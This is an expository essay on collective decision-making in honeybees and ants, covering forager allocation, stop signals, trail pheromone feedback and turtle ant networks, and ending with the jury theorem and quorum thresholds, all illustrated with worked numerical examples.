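Bidari, Peleg and Kilpatrick (2019) point out in *Social inhibition maintains adaptivity and consensus of honeybees foraging in dynamic environments* that a colony gathering food doesn't have to agree on one place, as a swarm choosing a nest does. Foraging is also continuous. Flowers open, run dry and close, so the colony has to keep moving its workers between patches.

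Bees use the waggle dance to advertise both flower patches and nest sites. A forager can keep advertising a patch for as long as it stays good because her dances don't get shorter from trip to trip, unlike a nest scout's.

### What a forager knows

A forager judges only the patch she is working. Its profitability depends on how sweet the nectar is, how easily she can collect it and how far she has to carry it. When she gets home, she hands her nectar to a receiver, a younger bee that stores it. She then abandons the patch, goes back to it, or dances to advertise it before going back. The more profitable the patch, the faster she works, the more she dances and the less likely she is to abandon it.

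Foragers without a patch find one by following dances. Experiments with two equally distant feeders suggest that a bee chooses a dance at random rather than picking the best. She seems to follow that one closely, so recruits divide among patches in proportion to the amount of dancing for each, as they do among nest sites. She could in principle compare dances, because she often follows several before she leaves, and dances for natural food sources differ in length more than a hundredfold.

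A new forager searches for about 80 minutes on average before she finds the patch. De Vries and Biesmeijer (1998), in *Modelling collective foraging by means of individual behaviour rules in honey-bees*, cite field measurements by Seeley in which recruits needed an average of 4.8 trips, at about 17 minutes a trip.

The forager also judges how fast nectar is coming into the hive by how long she waits for a receiver. When it is coming in fast, most receivers are busy, so she waits longer and is less likely to dance, and only the best patches still attract recruits. When food is scarce, the wait is short and foragers dance for mediocre patches too. After a long wait, a forager may perform a different dance, the tremble dance, which recruits more bees to unload nectar.

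A single wait is an unreliable measure of the colony's spare capacity. Suppose a forager approaches receivers at random until she finds a free one. If half are free, she needs two tries on average, and if one in ten is free, she needs ten. But even in the second case, 19% of foragers would find a free receiver within two tries and could wrongly conclude that the colony had plenty of spare capacity. The colony responds more reliably than a single forager because many foragers judge their waits separately.

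### From separate judgements to a shift of the workforce

*Collective Intelligence in Insect Colonies by Means of Self-Organization* (Camazine, 1994) describes a model, built from these rules by Scott Camazine and James Sneyd, of a colony with two nectar sources, A and B. At any moment each forager belongs to one of seven groups. She may be collecting nectar at A or B, unloading nectar from A or B, dancing for A or B, or following a dancer. Each group has its own leaving rate, and a rate of 0.01 per second means an average stay of 100 seconds.

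The quality of a source affects two choices. After unloading, a bee abandons her source with a probability that is higher for poor sources. If she stays with it, she dances with a probability that is higher for good ones. Bees who have abandoned a source join the followers, and the fraction of followers who go to A is

D_A t_A/(D_A t_A + D_B t_B).

Here D_A and D_B are the numbers of bees in the dancing groups, and t_A and t_B are the fractions of their time there that they spend dancing. A bee can switch from one source to the other only by abandoning hers and following a dancer.

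An invented example shows how quickly this process can shift foragers between two sources, A and B, without any bee comparing them. Fifty bees start at each source. After each trip, all the bees at A stay with it and 60% of them dance, while 20% of the bees at B abandon it and 10% of the rest dance. In the first round, the 10 bees that leave B find 30 dancers for A and 4 for B, so about nine go to A and one returns to B. B then has about 41 foragers, falling to 18 after five rounds and 6 after ten.

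The result depends on bees abandoning patch B as well as dancing for patch A. If bees never abandoned B, the bees dancing for A would have no followers left to recruit.

### Two feeders that changed places

In an experiment published in 1991, Seeley, Camazine and Sneyd placed two feeders 400 metres from a real colony's hive, one north and one south. At the start, 12 bees had learned to visit the north feeder and 15 the south one. De Vries and Biesmeijer report that the experimenters then changed the feeders' sucrose concentrations over two days. Concentrations are given in moles of sucrose per litre, and one mole is about 342 grams.

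| Feeder | 19 June, morning | 19 June, afternoon | 20 June, morning | 20 June, afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| South | 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.5 |

On the first morning the colony concentrated on the south feeder. After the swap at noon, fewer bees visited the south feeder and many more were recruited to the north feeder, until most foragers were there. At its busiest, the richer feeder drew about a hundred different bees in half an hour, up from the dozen or so that had started there. Camazine reports that the model, which used rates measured in individual bees, closely matched the colony's behaviour.

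The experimenters helped the colony by filling the north feeder with a solution of 1.0 rather than 0.75 on the first morning, so that its bees would not all abandon it. Some foragers were therefore still visiting the north feeder when the swap came and could report that it had improved. A colony that had completely abandoned a patch would need a scout, or a former forager checking on it, to discover the change.

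De Vries and Biesmeijer tried to reproduce both days by simulating each bee separately, but their first set of rules failed. In the half hour after the noon swap, the number of real bees visiting the south feeder dropped sharply, while the number of simulated bees did not drop at all, because a simulated bee had to visit the feeder once more to find out that it had become worse. The simulation matched the colony only after they added a rule that a bee needs about three more flights before she can reliably find a new source again, which caused many recent recruits to get lost.

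This rule may be wrong even though it works. Bees might have noticed from a distance that the feeder was deserted, or smelled a repellent scent that others had left. The drop may also not have been real. Seeley told de Vries and Biesmeijer that observers might have missed some bees after the swap, because the bees stayed so briefly and so many others were flying around.

On the second morning, more bees visited the south feeder even though its solution was weak. The simulated bees did this only when they remembered the feeder's best quality and the time of day they had found it, and flew out to check at that time. So a forager that rates only her own patch can still use what she remembers about it. De Vries and Biesmeijer warn, however, that different sets of individual rules can produce similar colony patterns.

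Their simulations also show that bees must abandon a poor source at a moderate rate. The best match came when a bee had a 7% chance per trip of abandoning the 0.75 solution. With no abandonment, bees from the south feeder kept returning to it, so few were available to recruit to the north feeder. With a 20% chance, bees also abandoned the 1.0 solution 5% of the time. Almost all of the north feeder's original visitors had left by noon, so recruitment to it was very slow when it became the better source. The colony also largely failed to adapt with only 50 bees, but it adapted with 100 to 250.

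Bees that judge a food source by an absolute standard, without comparing it with others, can also stay at a weaker source when a better one is available. When de Vries and Biesmeijer raised the weaker solution in their model to 1.5, a concentration real foragers had never abandoned, many simulated bees kept visiting it even though another feeder offered 2.5. The model left out the time returning foragers wait for another bee to take their nectar, which might make real bees more selective when nectar is plentiful.

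### Why equal gains are not the best gains

Each forager at a flower patch takes nectar that another could have collected, so a patch, unlike a feeder, usually can't supply the hundredth bee as well as the first. The colony should therefore use more than one patch, and it has to determine how many bees to send to each.

Bartholdi, Seeley, Tovey and Vande Vate studied the pattern and effectiveness of this allocation in 1993. The pattern follows from the rules already described. Suppose n bees work a patch and each gains w. After a trip, each performs an amount of dancing d(w) and abandons the patch with probability a(w). The patch gains recruits in proportion to n × d(w) and loses n × a(w) bees. For two patches A and B to keep steady numbers of foragers,

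d(w_A)/a(w_A) = d(w_B)/a(w_B).

Bees that gain more from a patch dance more and are less likely to abandon it, so this ratio is higher where the gain is higher. The two sides can be equal only if w_A = w_B. The colony therefore shifts bees towards the patch with the higher average gain until crowding makes the averages equal. If crowding never lowers the gain, as at an ample feeder, the averages can't become equal, and bees keep moving from the poorer source to the richer one.

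Total intake, however, is greatest when the last bee added to each patch increases the total by the same amount. Otherwise, the colony could gain by moving a bee to another patch. This increase is smaller than the average gain per bee because the new bee leaves less nectar for the others.

Suppose a colony has 60 foragers. Each of x bees at the richer patch gains 10 − 0.1x, and each of y bees at the poorer patch gains 6 − 0.1y. Equal averages put 50 bees at the richer patch and 10 at the poorer one. Every bee then gains 5, and the total is 300. To find the best split, write the total as

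x(10 − 0.1x) + y(6 − 0.1y).

One more bee adds about 10 − 0.2x at the richer patch and 6 − 0.2y at the poorer one. With x + y = 60, these gains are equal when x = 40 and y = 20. Each bee then gains 6 at the richer patch and 4 at the poorer one, for a total of 40 × 6 + 20 × 4 = 320.

No forager can detect the difference from her own intake, which reflects only the crowding that other bees cause. With 50 bees at the richer patch, the fiftieth collects 5 units but reduces the other 49 bees' intake by a total of 4.9. She therefore adds only 0.1 to the colony's intake, whereas she would add 3.9 at the poorer patch.

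The colony in this example collects 300, which is 94% of the best total, but it would collect the same amount by sending 30 bees to each patch, so the dancing and abandoning have gained it nothing over an even split. The rules help more when the patches differ more. If each bee at the poorer patch gained only 2 − 0.1y, the rules would send all 60 bees to the richer patch and collect 240, compared with 180 for an even split and 260 for the best possible split.

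The loss can also be larger than 6%. If the second patch yielded 5 units per bee regardless of how many came, a colony that equalized average yields would again send 50 bees to the first patch and collect 300 units in total. The best split would send only 25 there and collect 362.5, so the colony would lose about 17%. A percentage of the optimum is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the gains available at each patch and how a simpler policy would perform.

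Simulated colonies reach equal average gains only in some circumstances. Real colonies may often be far from any steady state, because a recruit needs more than an hour to find her patch and the flowers may have changed by then.

When two food sources are equally good, bees use both equally, whereas ants that lay scent trails tend to concentrate on one, according to a 1997 review by Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues. In the bee model, each source attracts recruits in proportion to the dancing for it, so a source with 60% of the foragers gets 60% of the recruits and its share doesn't grow. Chance can still make the numbers at the two sources diverge, as it has in some simulations, but crowding at real flowers would tend to even them out.

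### Stop signals about danger and crowding

Foragers that have run into trouble at a food source direct stop signals at bees dancing for that same source, whereas nest scouts mostly direct them at bees dancing for a rival site. Nieh showed in 2010 that attacks by other honeybees at a food source lead to stop signals in the hive. He also imitated a predator by pinching the hind legs of visiting bees with forceps. *The anti-waggle dance* (Kietzman and Visscher, 2015) reports that both attacked and pinched bees were more likely to signal bees dancing for the feeder they had visited than bees dancing for other places. Bees that had met no trouble were much less likely to signal at all.

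The signals cut dances short, so fewer recruits fly to the dangerous patch. The dancer's own visit may have been safe, and without the signal she would keep dancing. The colony is then acting on information about the patch that she does not have.

Lau and Nieh found in 2010 that stop signals also increased as a feeder became more crowded, but the reason is less clear. Bees that had waited for a place at the feeder received more signals but did not send more, as they should have if they were reporting the crowding. Kietzman and Visscher suggest that crowding may keep more foragers in the hive, where they have more chances to signal.

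Experiments with feeders may also give misleading results, because feeders concentrate a lot of sugar in one place. When Nieh watched a colony with a feeder in 1993, tremble dancers were the bees most likely to give stop signals. Pastor and Seeley (2005) watched a colony that had only natural food and found that most of the signallers were dance followers, most of whom had not been tremble dancing. Bees seldom gather in large numbers at scattered flowers, so fights and queues may be less common there than at feeders.

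The contrast with swarms is also only partial. Kietzman and Visscher mention unpublished observations of swarms with two nest boxes of different sizes, in which much of the signalling was between supporters of the same box. It is unknown why those scouts interrupted others that supported the same box.

Signals about crowding could in principle correct the misallocation that equal averages cause. In the example with 60 foragers, the best split leaves bees gaining 6 at the richer patch and 4 at the poorer one. The ordinary rules would undo this split, because bees at the richer patch dance more and abandon less. If the ratio of dancing to abandonment is proportional to the gain, stop signals would keep the split steady by cutting dancing for the richer patch by a third. Signals that increase with crowding shift foragers in the right direction, but the feeder experiments did not measure whether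 they shift about the right number.

### When dancing pays

A dance helps the colony only if recruits find better food, or find it sooner, than they would on their own. *Honeybee colonies achieve fitness through dancing* tested this by comparing colonies that danced normally with colonies whose dances did not indicate direction. The colonies without direction information recruited foragers to syrup feeders less effectively. At natural food sources, direction information sometimes increased the amount of food collected and sometimes made no difference.

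Disoriented dances still arouse other foragers and carry the scent of the flowers, so the experiment measures the value of the directions alone. Scent may be enough when flowers are easy to find. The study suggests that directions matter most when food is hard to find, varies in richness and doesn't last long. A feeder is a single rich source, so feeder experiments probably overstate how much directions usually help.

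I'Anson Price and colleagues reported in 2019 that honeybees in a challenging environment foraged more successfully without the dance's information. One possible reason is that a recruit who needs 80 minutes to find the advertised patch could have spent that time searching for a nearer one.

Another possible reason is that recruitment ties a colony to the past. In the model by Bidari and colleagues, bees forage at a feeder that switches between full and empty. They abandon it at a rate γ and recruit others at a rate β. Without stop signals, the share u of bees still foraging at an empty feeder changes as

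du/dt = −(γ − β)u − βu².

If γ is 0.1 per minute and the bees don't recruit, the number of bees at the empty feeder halves every 7 minutes. If β is 0.08, recruits keep replacing bees that leave, so once few bees remain, their number takes about 35 minutes to halve. If β is greater than γ, bees never completely abandon the feeder. The strategies that collected the most food in this model used no recruitment. When the feeder switched quickly or its food was poor, these strategies used strong inhibition, in which bees that had noticed the food was gone stopped others from going.

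Two of the model's assumptions reduce the benefit of dancing. Its bees recruit at the same rate for an empty feeder as for a full one, whereas real foragers stop dancing when a source gets worse. Its uncommitted bees can also find the feeder on their own, which removes the main reason to follow a dance. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a colony needs a way to abandon a failed source than that it would do better without dances.

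When two feeders kept swapping quality, the model colony usually collected the most food if bees from the better feeder converted bees from the worse one directly, so that they did not spend time uncommitted. Cross-inhibition, in which supporters of different options send each other stop signals, helps a swarm settle on one nest, but it was riskier for foraging. Bidari and colleagues explain in their preprint that strong stop signals could trap the colony at the worse feeder after a swap, because its many supporters silenced the few who had found the better one.

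Inhibition between bees from the same feeder did nearly as well as direct conversion, and slightly better when the feeders switched very quickly. Bidari and colleagues write that foraging experiments have not reported this form of inhibition. Nieh's bees did something similar when they signaled to dancers for a feeder where they themselves had been attacked, but they were responding to danger. To test the model, an experimenter could weaken the syrup at a safe, uncrowded feeder and record whether bees that notice the change start to interrupt dancers that have not yet returned to the feeder.

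## How ant trails find short routes and get stuck on long ones

An ant's scent trail keeps recruiting other ants after she has left, whereas a honeybee recruits only while she is dancing. The lasting trail lets a colony find a short route to food without any ant measuring it, but it can also keep the colony on a long route after a shorter one has opened.

Much of the evidence comes from the Argentine ant (*Linepithema humile*), which sees poorly and relies heavily on scent. Workers lay pheromone as they walk and turn towards areas with more of it. Aron and Pasteels (1989), in *Spatial Organisation in the Argentine Ant*, found that workers exploring new ground marked it on the way out and back, making longer and more frequent marks on the return. Each ant that follows a trail therefore strengthens it for the next, creating positive feedback.

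### Two branches to the same food

In *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant* (1989), Goss, Aron and Deneubourg connected a nest to food with a bridge that split into two branches and then rejoined. One branch was twice as long as the other. When both were open from the start, most of the traffic usually ended up on the shorter one.

The shorter branch gains scent first because ants that take it arrive sooner. Suppose 20 ants leave the nest and, with no scent to guide them, ten take each branch. The ten on the short branch reach the far end while the others are still walking. When they head home with food, the only scent at the far fork is on the short branch, so they tend to go back that way and mark it again. They also get back to the nest first, and their second layer of scent draws the next ants leaving the nest.

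The short branch loses this advantage once traffic is steady. As many ants then leave the long branch each minute as enter it, so the number of crossings per minute no longer depends on how long a crossing takes. Length matters mainly at the start and while traffic is growing, because the ants arriving by the long branch at any moment set out earlier, when fewer ants were setting out.

Jean-Louis Deneubourg and his collaborators also tested a bridge with two equal branches. The ants used both branches about equally at first but eventually settled on one (Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues, 2012, *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants*). Since neither branch was shorter, chance determined which one they settled on. A slight preference can also influence the choice. Dussutour, Deneubourg and Fourcassié added a wall to one of two equal branches and found that trail laying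 amplified the ants' weak tendency to walk along walls (2005, *Amplification of individual preferences in a social context*).

### How a small lead grows

Deneubourg's group described the ants' choice with a formula. If a ants have already used branch A and b ants have used branch B, the next ant takes A with probability

(k + a)ⁿ/[(k + a)ⁿ + (k + b)ⁿ].

The constant k determines how much scent it takes to influence an ant noticeably, and n determines how sharply she responds to a difference. Values of k = 20 and n = 2 fit the bridge experiments. After a single ant has used branch A, the next ant has only a 52% chance of taking it. A lead of 10 to 0 raises this to 69%, and a lead of 200 to 0 raises it to 99%.

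A branch's lead grows because n is greater than 1. On well-marked branches, where k makes little difference, a branch with 60% of past crossings attracts 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, of the next ants when n is 2. If n were 1, it would attract only 60%, and the split between two equal branches would usually drift to between 35% and 65% and stay there. Honeybee foragers respond to dances roughly in proportion, which is why they can keep using two equal feeders. The ants' steeper response breaks the tie without anything like the stop signals that break deadlocks in honeybee swarms.

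The formula describes the colony's traffic, and a single ant may follow a gentler rule. Perna and colleagues let 12 groups of 1,000 Argentine ants explore an empty arena and analysed about 600,000 short stretches of walking. They could not measure the scent directly, so they estimated it from the number of ants that had passed each point. With L units of scent ahead on her left and R on her right, an ant turned by an angle proportional to

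(L − R)/(L + R).

This rule has no exponent to exaggerate small differences, but an ant makes many small turns on her way to a fork, and the pull of the stronger trail adds up while her random errors partly cancel. Suppose that by the time she arrives, a trail entirely on one side would shift her 2.5 times as far as her random turns typically do. If the scent is split 60 to 40, the trail shifts her a fifth as far, or half the typical random shift, and she takes the stronger branch 69% of the time. If the split is 80 to 20, she takes it 93% of the time. With n = 2 and well-marked branches, the formula gives 69% and 94% for the same splits.

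Perna and colleagues simulated ants that followed the gentler rule on a bridge, and about 70% of them ended up on one branch. They had measured the ants' movements in an open arena, where walls matter less than on a bridge, so they caution that the simulation shows that the gentler rule can produce a collective choice but not how strong that choice would be.

### Why a late short cut fails

Goss and colleagues also gave colonies only the long branch for half an hour before adding the short one. The ants mostly stayed on the long branch because it already had a scent trail that strongly attracted newcomers, while the short branch had no scent.

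With 200 crossings on the long branch and none on the short one, the formula gives the next ant a 0.8% chance of taking the short one. Each ant that takes the long branch makes the next one less likely to take the short one. If the scent never faded, only about two ants on average would take the short branch, however long the experiment ran. Most of the ants that made the 200 crossings were following the ones before them, so the crossings are weaker evidence for the long branch than 200 independent judgements would be.

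Scent does fade, but this need not free the colony. Let a and b now stand for the scent on each branch, measured in fresh crossings. The amounts hold steady when the traffic divides in the same ratio as the scent:

(k + a)²/(k + b)² = a/b.

Multiplying out gives

(a − b)(ab − k²) = 0.

Either the amounts on the two branches, a and b, are equal or ab = k², which is 400. If the total is 100, the unequal solution is about 96 on one branch and 4 on the other. An unequal solution exists only if the total is above 40, and then an equal split is unstable, so the colony stays on whichever branch it has settled on. The calculation omits the branches' lengths because they make no difference once traffic is steady.

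Light traffic is enough to keep a colony stuck. Perna and colleagues cite measurements in which a synthetic version of the trail pheromone lost half its effect in about 30 minutes, while extracts from real ants took about four hours. If the scent halves every 30 minutes, one crossing a minute maintains about 43 crossings' worth, just enough to lock the colony in. If it halves every four hours, one ant every eight or nine minutes would do the same. These rates depend on k, which comes from fitting the formula to data from a bridge and could differ on other surfaces.

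### Ways off the long branch

The black garden ant (*Lasius niger*) depends less on which branch gains scent first. Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992) gave colonies two paths of various lengths and shapes, and a large majority of foragers consistently chose the shorter one. Comparing models with the experiments, they concluded that U-turns contributed much more to this preference than marking in both directions. An ant that turns back never marks the rest of the long path, and she gets another chance to choose at the fork. Ants also laid less scent on the longer path. Turning back and marking less still favour the short path once traffic is steady, whereas arriving early no longer does.

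In the model, a colony can leave a long branch if ants mark it less heavily and traffic is light enough. Suppose traffic could maintain 100 units of scent, with one unit per crossing, but ants lay only half as much on the long branch. That branch then holds 50 units, and a new short branch at first attracts 7.5% of ants instead of 2.7%. Scent builds up on the short branch until it carries about 97% of the traffic. But with ten crossings a minute and a scent half-life of 30 minutes, even half-strength marking leaves about 216 units on the long branch, and the colony keeps using it.

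Crowding can also push ants off an established trail. Audrey Dussutour's group had black garden ants cross a forked bridge to reach sugar solution. According to Science News' *Road rage keeps ants moving smoothly*, the ants mostly used one branch when the bridge was wide, but on a narrow bridge they pushed one another aside and used both. This spreads traffic out, but it would not favour short branches over long ones.

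Argentine ants can recover when their route closes. Reid, Sumpter and Beekman (2011) tested this in *Optimisation in a natural system* with a maze based on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Each junction stood for an arrangement of the discs and each corridor for a legal move. Two copies of this network, joined by two bridges, gave the ants 32,768 possible routes between nest and food. The two shortest ran along the outer edges. After an hour, the experimenters blocked the bridge the ants used most and recorded the ants for another hour.

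Of the 12 colonies in Asaf Shtull-Trauring's 2010 *Haaretz* report, 83% found a shortest route in the first hour, and after the blockage nearly 86% of the remaining colonies found the best route still open. These percentages fit 10 of 12 colonies and 6 of 7, so they are rough estimates. Reid and colleagues also found that colonies built more efficient trails and adapted better if they could explore the maze before it contained food. The scent they left while exploring apparently helped them find another way through.

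The maze's layout may have helped the ants. The shortest routes ran along the outer edges, which the ants also seemed to prefer in an open version without the puzzle's walls. The experimenters therefore ran a version in which they blocked both bridges after an hour and opened a new one in the middle, so that the ants could no longer find the best route just by following the edges. The ants adapted to this change too.

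Ants recover from a blockage more easily than they give up a long route that still works. Ants that reach a wall have to turn back, so they can no longer get to the food and reinforce the whole trail. When Goss and colleagues added a short branch, the long one still led to food, so its trail kept getting stronger. The maze experiment shows that Argentine ants can replace a blocked route, but not that they would leave a working route for a better one.

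### Robots that take the straighter branch

The shape of a trail network can also steer ants towards short routes. In several species, trails leading away from the nest fork at an average angle of about 60 degrees. An ant leaving the nest therefore meets two branches that each bend about 30 degrees from her path. When she returns to the same fork, the branch leading to the nest bends by about 30 degrees, while the other bends by about 120 degrees and leads away from it. Argentine ants tend to take the straighter branch, and Garnier, Guérécheau and colleagues (2009) found in *Path selection and foraging efficiency in Argentine ant transport networks* that this preference improved a colony's choice of route.

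An ant doesn't have to measure angles to favour the straighter branch at a fork. Garnier, Combe and colleagues (2013), in *Do Ants Need to Estimate the Geometrical Properties of Trail Bifurcations*, built networks of corridors for groups of ten robots, each about two centimetres long. A projector drew a fading trail of light behind each robot in place of pheromone. The robots turned towards brighter light, avoided obstacles and otherwise moved roughly forward with random changes of direction. Before trails had built up, they took the straighter branch at uneven forks in 107 of 145 choices (74%). Real ants had done so in 126 of 192 (66%), and the difference was not significant. The experiment shows that forward movement and collisions with walls are enough to produce the preference, although real ants might still sense the angle.

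The robots ran 15 trials in a network with only even forks and 15 in a network with uneven ones. They ended up on a shortest route in every trial, but switched routes less often in the network with uneven forks. Garnier and colleagues then used simulations to separate the effects of fork shape and trails. Without trails, uneven forks increased the number of successful round trips by only 5%. Trails increased it by 30% in the even network and 80% in the uneven one. Uneven forks and trails together therefore gave about 1.9 times as many trips as even forks without trails, compared with less than 1.4 times if their separate effects had multiplied. A small preference at each fork makes the first trail more likely to be a good one, and feedback then strengthens that trail.

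### Turtle ants and their winding trails

Turtle ants (*Cephalotes goniodontus*) live in the trees of tropical dry forest in western Mexico and rarely come down to the ground. Each colony has several nests in dead wood, and trails along twigs and vines connect the nests to one another and to food. Gordon (2012), in *The Dynamics of Foraging Trails in the Tropical Arboreal Ant Cephalotes goniodontus*, found that these trails were two to five times as long as the straight-line distance. Ants from one colony walked 39.6 metres to reach a tree 8 metres away. At the average speed Gordon measured, 4.39 centimetres per second, an ant would take about 15 minutes to walk that trail, compared with 3 minutes for a straight line.

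Because the ants can't walk through the air, it is fairer to compare their trails with other routes through the same vegetation than with a straight line. Chandrasekhar, Marshall and colleagues (2021), in *Better tired than lost*, mapped the trails of four colonies, along with most of the vegetation up to five junctions away. For each of 36 trail maps, they generated 100,000 random networks that connected the same nests and food sources, and ranked the ants' network among them. They also searched by computer for networks that did well on each of four measures. One measure was how many different ways ants could cross each junction, since a trail is easier to reinforce if every ant crosses at the same place.

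| Measure to keep low | Ants' lead over a typical random network (percentile points) | Ants' shortfall from the optimized network (percentile points) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of junctions | 47 | 3 |
| Ways to cross a junction | 42 | 6 |
| Average length of the segments between junctions | 1 | 49 |
| Total length of the network | 46 | 3 |

The turtle ants didn't choose short segments between junctions, but their networks were still short overall because they passed through few junctions. The paper's subtitle says that the ants favour coherence "over short edges", which refers to these individual segments and doesn't mean that the ants prefer long routes.

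The rankings also don't measure how many metres the ants could have saved. Chandrasekhar and colleagues made the random networks by letting a simulated path wander until it reached the network, which can produce very roundabout paths. A trail could be shorter than 97% of them and still be much longer than the shortest route. The 36 maps also come from only four colonies, whose trails changed little from day to day, so the maps are not independent tests.

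Keeping to few junctions makes sense because an ant can leave the trail at any of them, and she may then lay scent along a useless branch and lead others astray. If an ant has a 2% chance of straying at each junction, about 45% of ants get through a route with 40 junctions without straying, compared with 67% on a route with 20. Even if the 20-junction route is 30% longer and each trip takes 30% more time, the same number of foragers completes about 15% more successful trips per hour on it.

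Turtle ants' scent also seems to fade much faster than Argentine ants'. Chandrasekhar and colleagues cite an estimated decay rate of 0.02 per second, at which the scent loses half its strength in about 35 seconds. They counted a path as a trail if at least ten ants passed in 15 minutes, or one every 90 seconds. At that rate of traffic, only about a sixth of one ant's scent is left when the next arrives. Such a short-lived trail should be easier to abandon than an Argentine ant trail, but it depends more on successive ants taking exactly the same path.

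The trails can last for days. Two of the six colonies that Gordon followed used the same path for eight days, apart from one detour around a broken branch. When wind blew another colony's branch away from its tree, the ants waited at the gap until the branch swung back. Colonies also improve their trails gradually. Chandrasekhar and colleagues observed a colony that, from one day to the next, stopped using six junctions and switched to a stretch where every junction was easy to follow. At one of the abandoned junctions, successive ants had been unlikely to take the same path.

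### Which route counts as optimal

A trail can be optimal only by a stated measure, such as distance, time or the number of ants lost along the way. On the double bridge, the experimenters chose distance, and the shorter branch was better because both led to the same food. Even then, whether the Argentine ants found the short branch depended on which branch opened first, so their rule leads them to the shortest path only under certain starting conditions.

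Computer scientists who borrowed the idea of ant trails changed it to keep the trails from getting stuck on long routes. In ant colony optimization, a method for finding short routes through networks, each virtual ant completes a route and then lays scent in inverse proportion to its length. As Reid and colleagues describe it, the scent evaporates after each round, and after many rounds the shortest route, or one close to it, remains. Because the virtual ants use the length of the whole route, which an Argentine ant does not need to know, the algorithm's success is not evidence that real trails are equally good.

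It is uncertain what turtle ants' trails minimize. If researchers choose a measure after seeing which ones the trails do well on, they can make almost any trail look optimal. Chandrasekhar and colleagues reduce this danger by testing four measures, one of which the ants failed, and by rating junctions on the plants' structure rather than on what the ants did. But the number of junctions and the total length rose and fell together, so the maps can't show which of them matters to the ants. An experimenter could separate them by offering a colony two artificial routes, a short one with many junctions and a longer one with few. To show that the colony benefits from its choice, the experimenter would also have to measure how much food arrives by each route and how many ants get lost. Chandrasekhar and colleagues say it is still unknown whether differences between colonies' trails affect how well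 they reproduce.

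## When many independent judgements beat one

Insects that judge separately can add much more evidence about a choice than ants that merely follow a trail. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how much a group gains by combining separate judgements. Biologists often use his result, the jury theorem, to explain why colonies choose well.

### The jury theorem

Suppose a group votes on two options, one of which is right. Each voter independently picks the right one with probability p, and the majority decides. With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, so its accuracy is

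p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If p is 0.6, this is 0.216 + 0.432, or about 65%. For any odd number of voters n, the accuracy is the sum of

C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. Eleven voters who are each right 60% of the time give a majority that is right about 75% of the time, and 101 such voters give one that is right 98% of the time.

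Accuracy rises with group size because chance errors increasingly cancel out. Of 101 voters, about 61 will be right on average, with a standard deviation of about five. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer vote correctly, which is about two standard deviations below average. As the group grows, the average margin grows in proportion to group size, but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to its square root, so accuracy approaches 100%.

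Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that voters want the same outcome, judge independently, are equally competent and are right more than half the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote is right about 25% of the time with 11 voters and only 2% with 101. House-hunting scouts mostly want the same outcome, because nearly all of them depend on the colony's success. Their judgements are less likely to be independent, because they recruit one another.

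### What copying costs

Copying can cancel much of the benefit of a large group. Suppose that on half of all occasions, all 101 voters copy a single voter. The group is right 60% of the time when they copy and 98% when they vote independently, for an average of about 79%. Adding more voters barely helps, because the average can never exceed 80%.

A few habitual copiers also greatly reduce the group's accuracy. If 20 of the 101 voters always copy the same person, those 21 vote as a block. The copied voter is right 60% of the time, and then the majority is almost certain to be right too. When she is wrong, at least 51 of the other 80 must be right to outvote the block, which happens only about 28% of the time. The group's accuracy is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.28, or about 71%. If 50 voters copy her, the block is a majority and the group is no more accurate than she is.

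Individuals can also make the same mistake without copying each other. A nest that is shaded one morning may seem dark to every rock ant that inspects it then. Kao and Couzin (2014) argue in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* that small groups are often the most accurate when the environment is complex, partly because individuals rely on shared cues.

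In an invented example, each voter relies half the time on a private cue that is right 80% of the time, and half the time on a shared cue that is right 70% of the time. A single voter is right 75% of the time. Each voter is right 90% of the time when the shared cue is right, and 40% of the time when it is wrong. By majority vote, a group of five is right most often, about 79% of the time. A group of 101 is right only about 71% of the time, because the majority in a large group almost always matches the shared cue, even when that cue is wrong.

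### A quorum as a way of pooling judgements

A scout judging a single site can accept a bad one (a false positive) or reject a good one (a false negative). These two errors are rarely equally likely, although the jury theorem assumes they are by giving each voter a single accuracy.

A quorum can make a colony less likely than a single scout to reject a good site or accept a bad one. Suppose ten scouts inspect a site independently, and each accepts a good site with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.2. If the colony commits when at least five accept, it accepts a good site with probability of about 0.95 and a bad one with probability of about 0.03. A quorum of three would accept almost a third of bad sites, and a quorum of eight would reject more than 60% of good ones.

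In 2013 Max Wolf and colleagues argued that a group can improve on its members in both respects if its quorum, as a share of the group, lies between their false-positive and true-positive rates, which are 20% and 70% in the example. In a large group, close to 70% of scouts will accept a good site and close to 20% will accept a bad one, so any threshold in between will separate the two. The researchers tested the idea on people in a simulated predator-detection task. After seeing what others had chosen, participants detected more real threats and raised fewer false alarms, and the improvement was larger in bigger groups. They also used thresholds within the predicted range and adjusted them to how well the group was doing.

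Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, worked out when a simple majority is the wrong threshold. They assumed that each individual receives a noisy signal and judges it by the standard that would be best if it were deciding alone, given how common each situation is and how harmful each mistake is. In many cases, that standard makes individuals accept so readily, or so rarely, that a majority vote fails.

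In one model setting, 70% of sites are good, and accepting a bad site is as harmful as rejecting a good one. The best standard for a lone scout accepts about 91% of good sites and 64% of bad ones, so she is right about 75% of the time. A majority vote by 101 such scouts accepts almost every site, so it is right only 70% of the time, less often than one scout. If the quorum is 76 of the 101, the group is right more than 99% of the time.

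Now suppose that accepting a bad site is ten times as harmful as rejecting a good one. A lone scout should then accept only about 17% of good sites and 2.5% of bad ones, which makes her right just 41% of the time. A majority vote among such scouts rejects nearly every site and does worse than a lone scout, as the jury theorem predicts. But if the quorum is eight out of 101 scouts, the group is again right more than 99% of the time, because even a few acceptances are strong evidence when scouts are this cautious.

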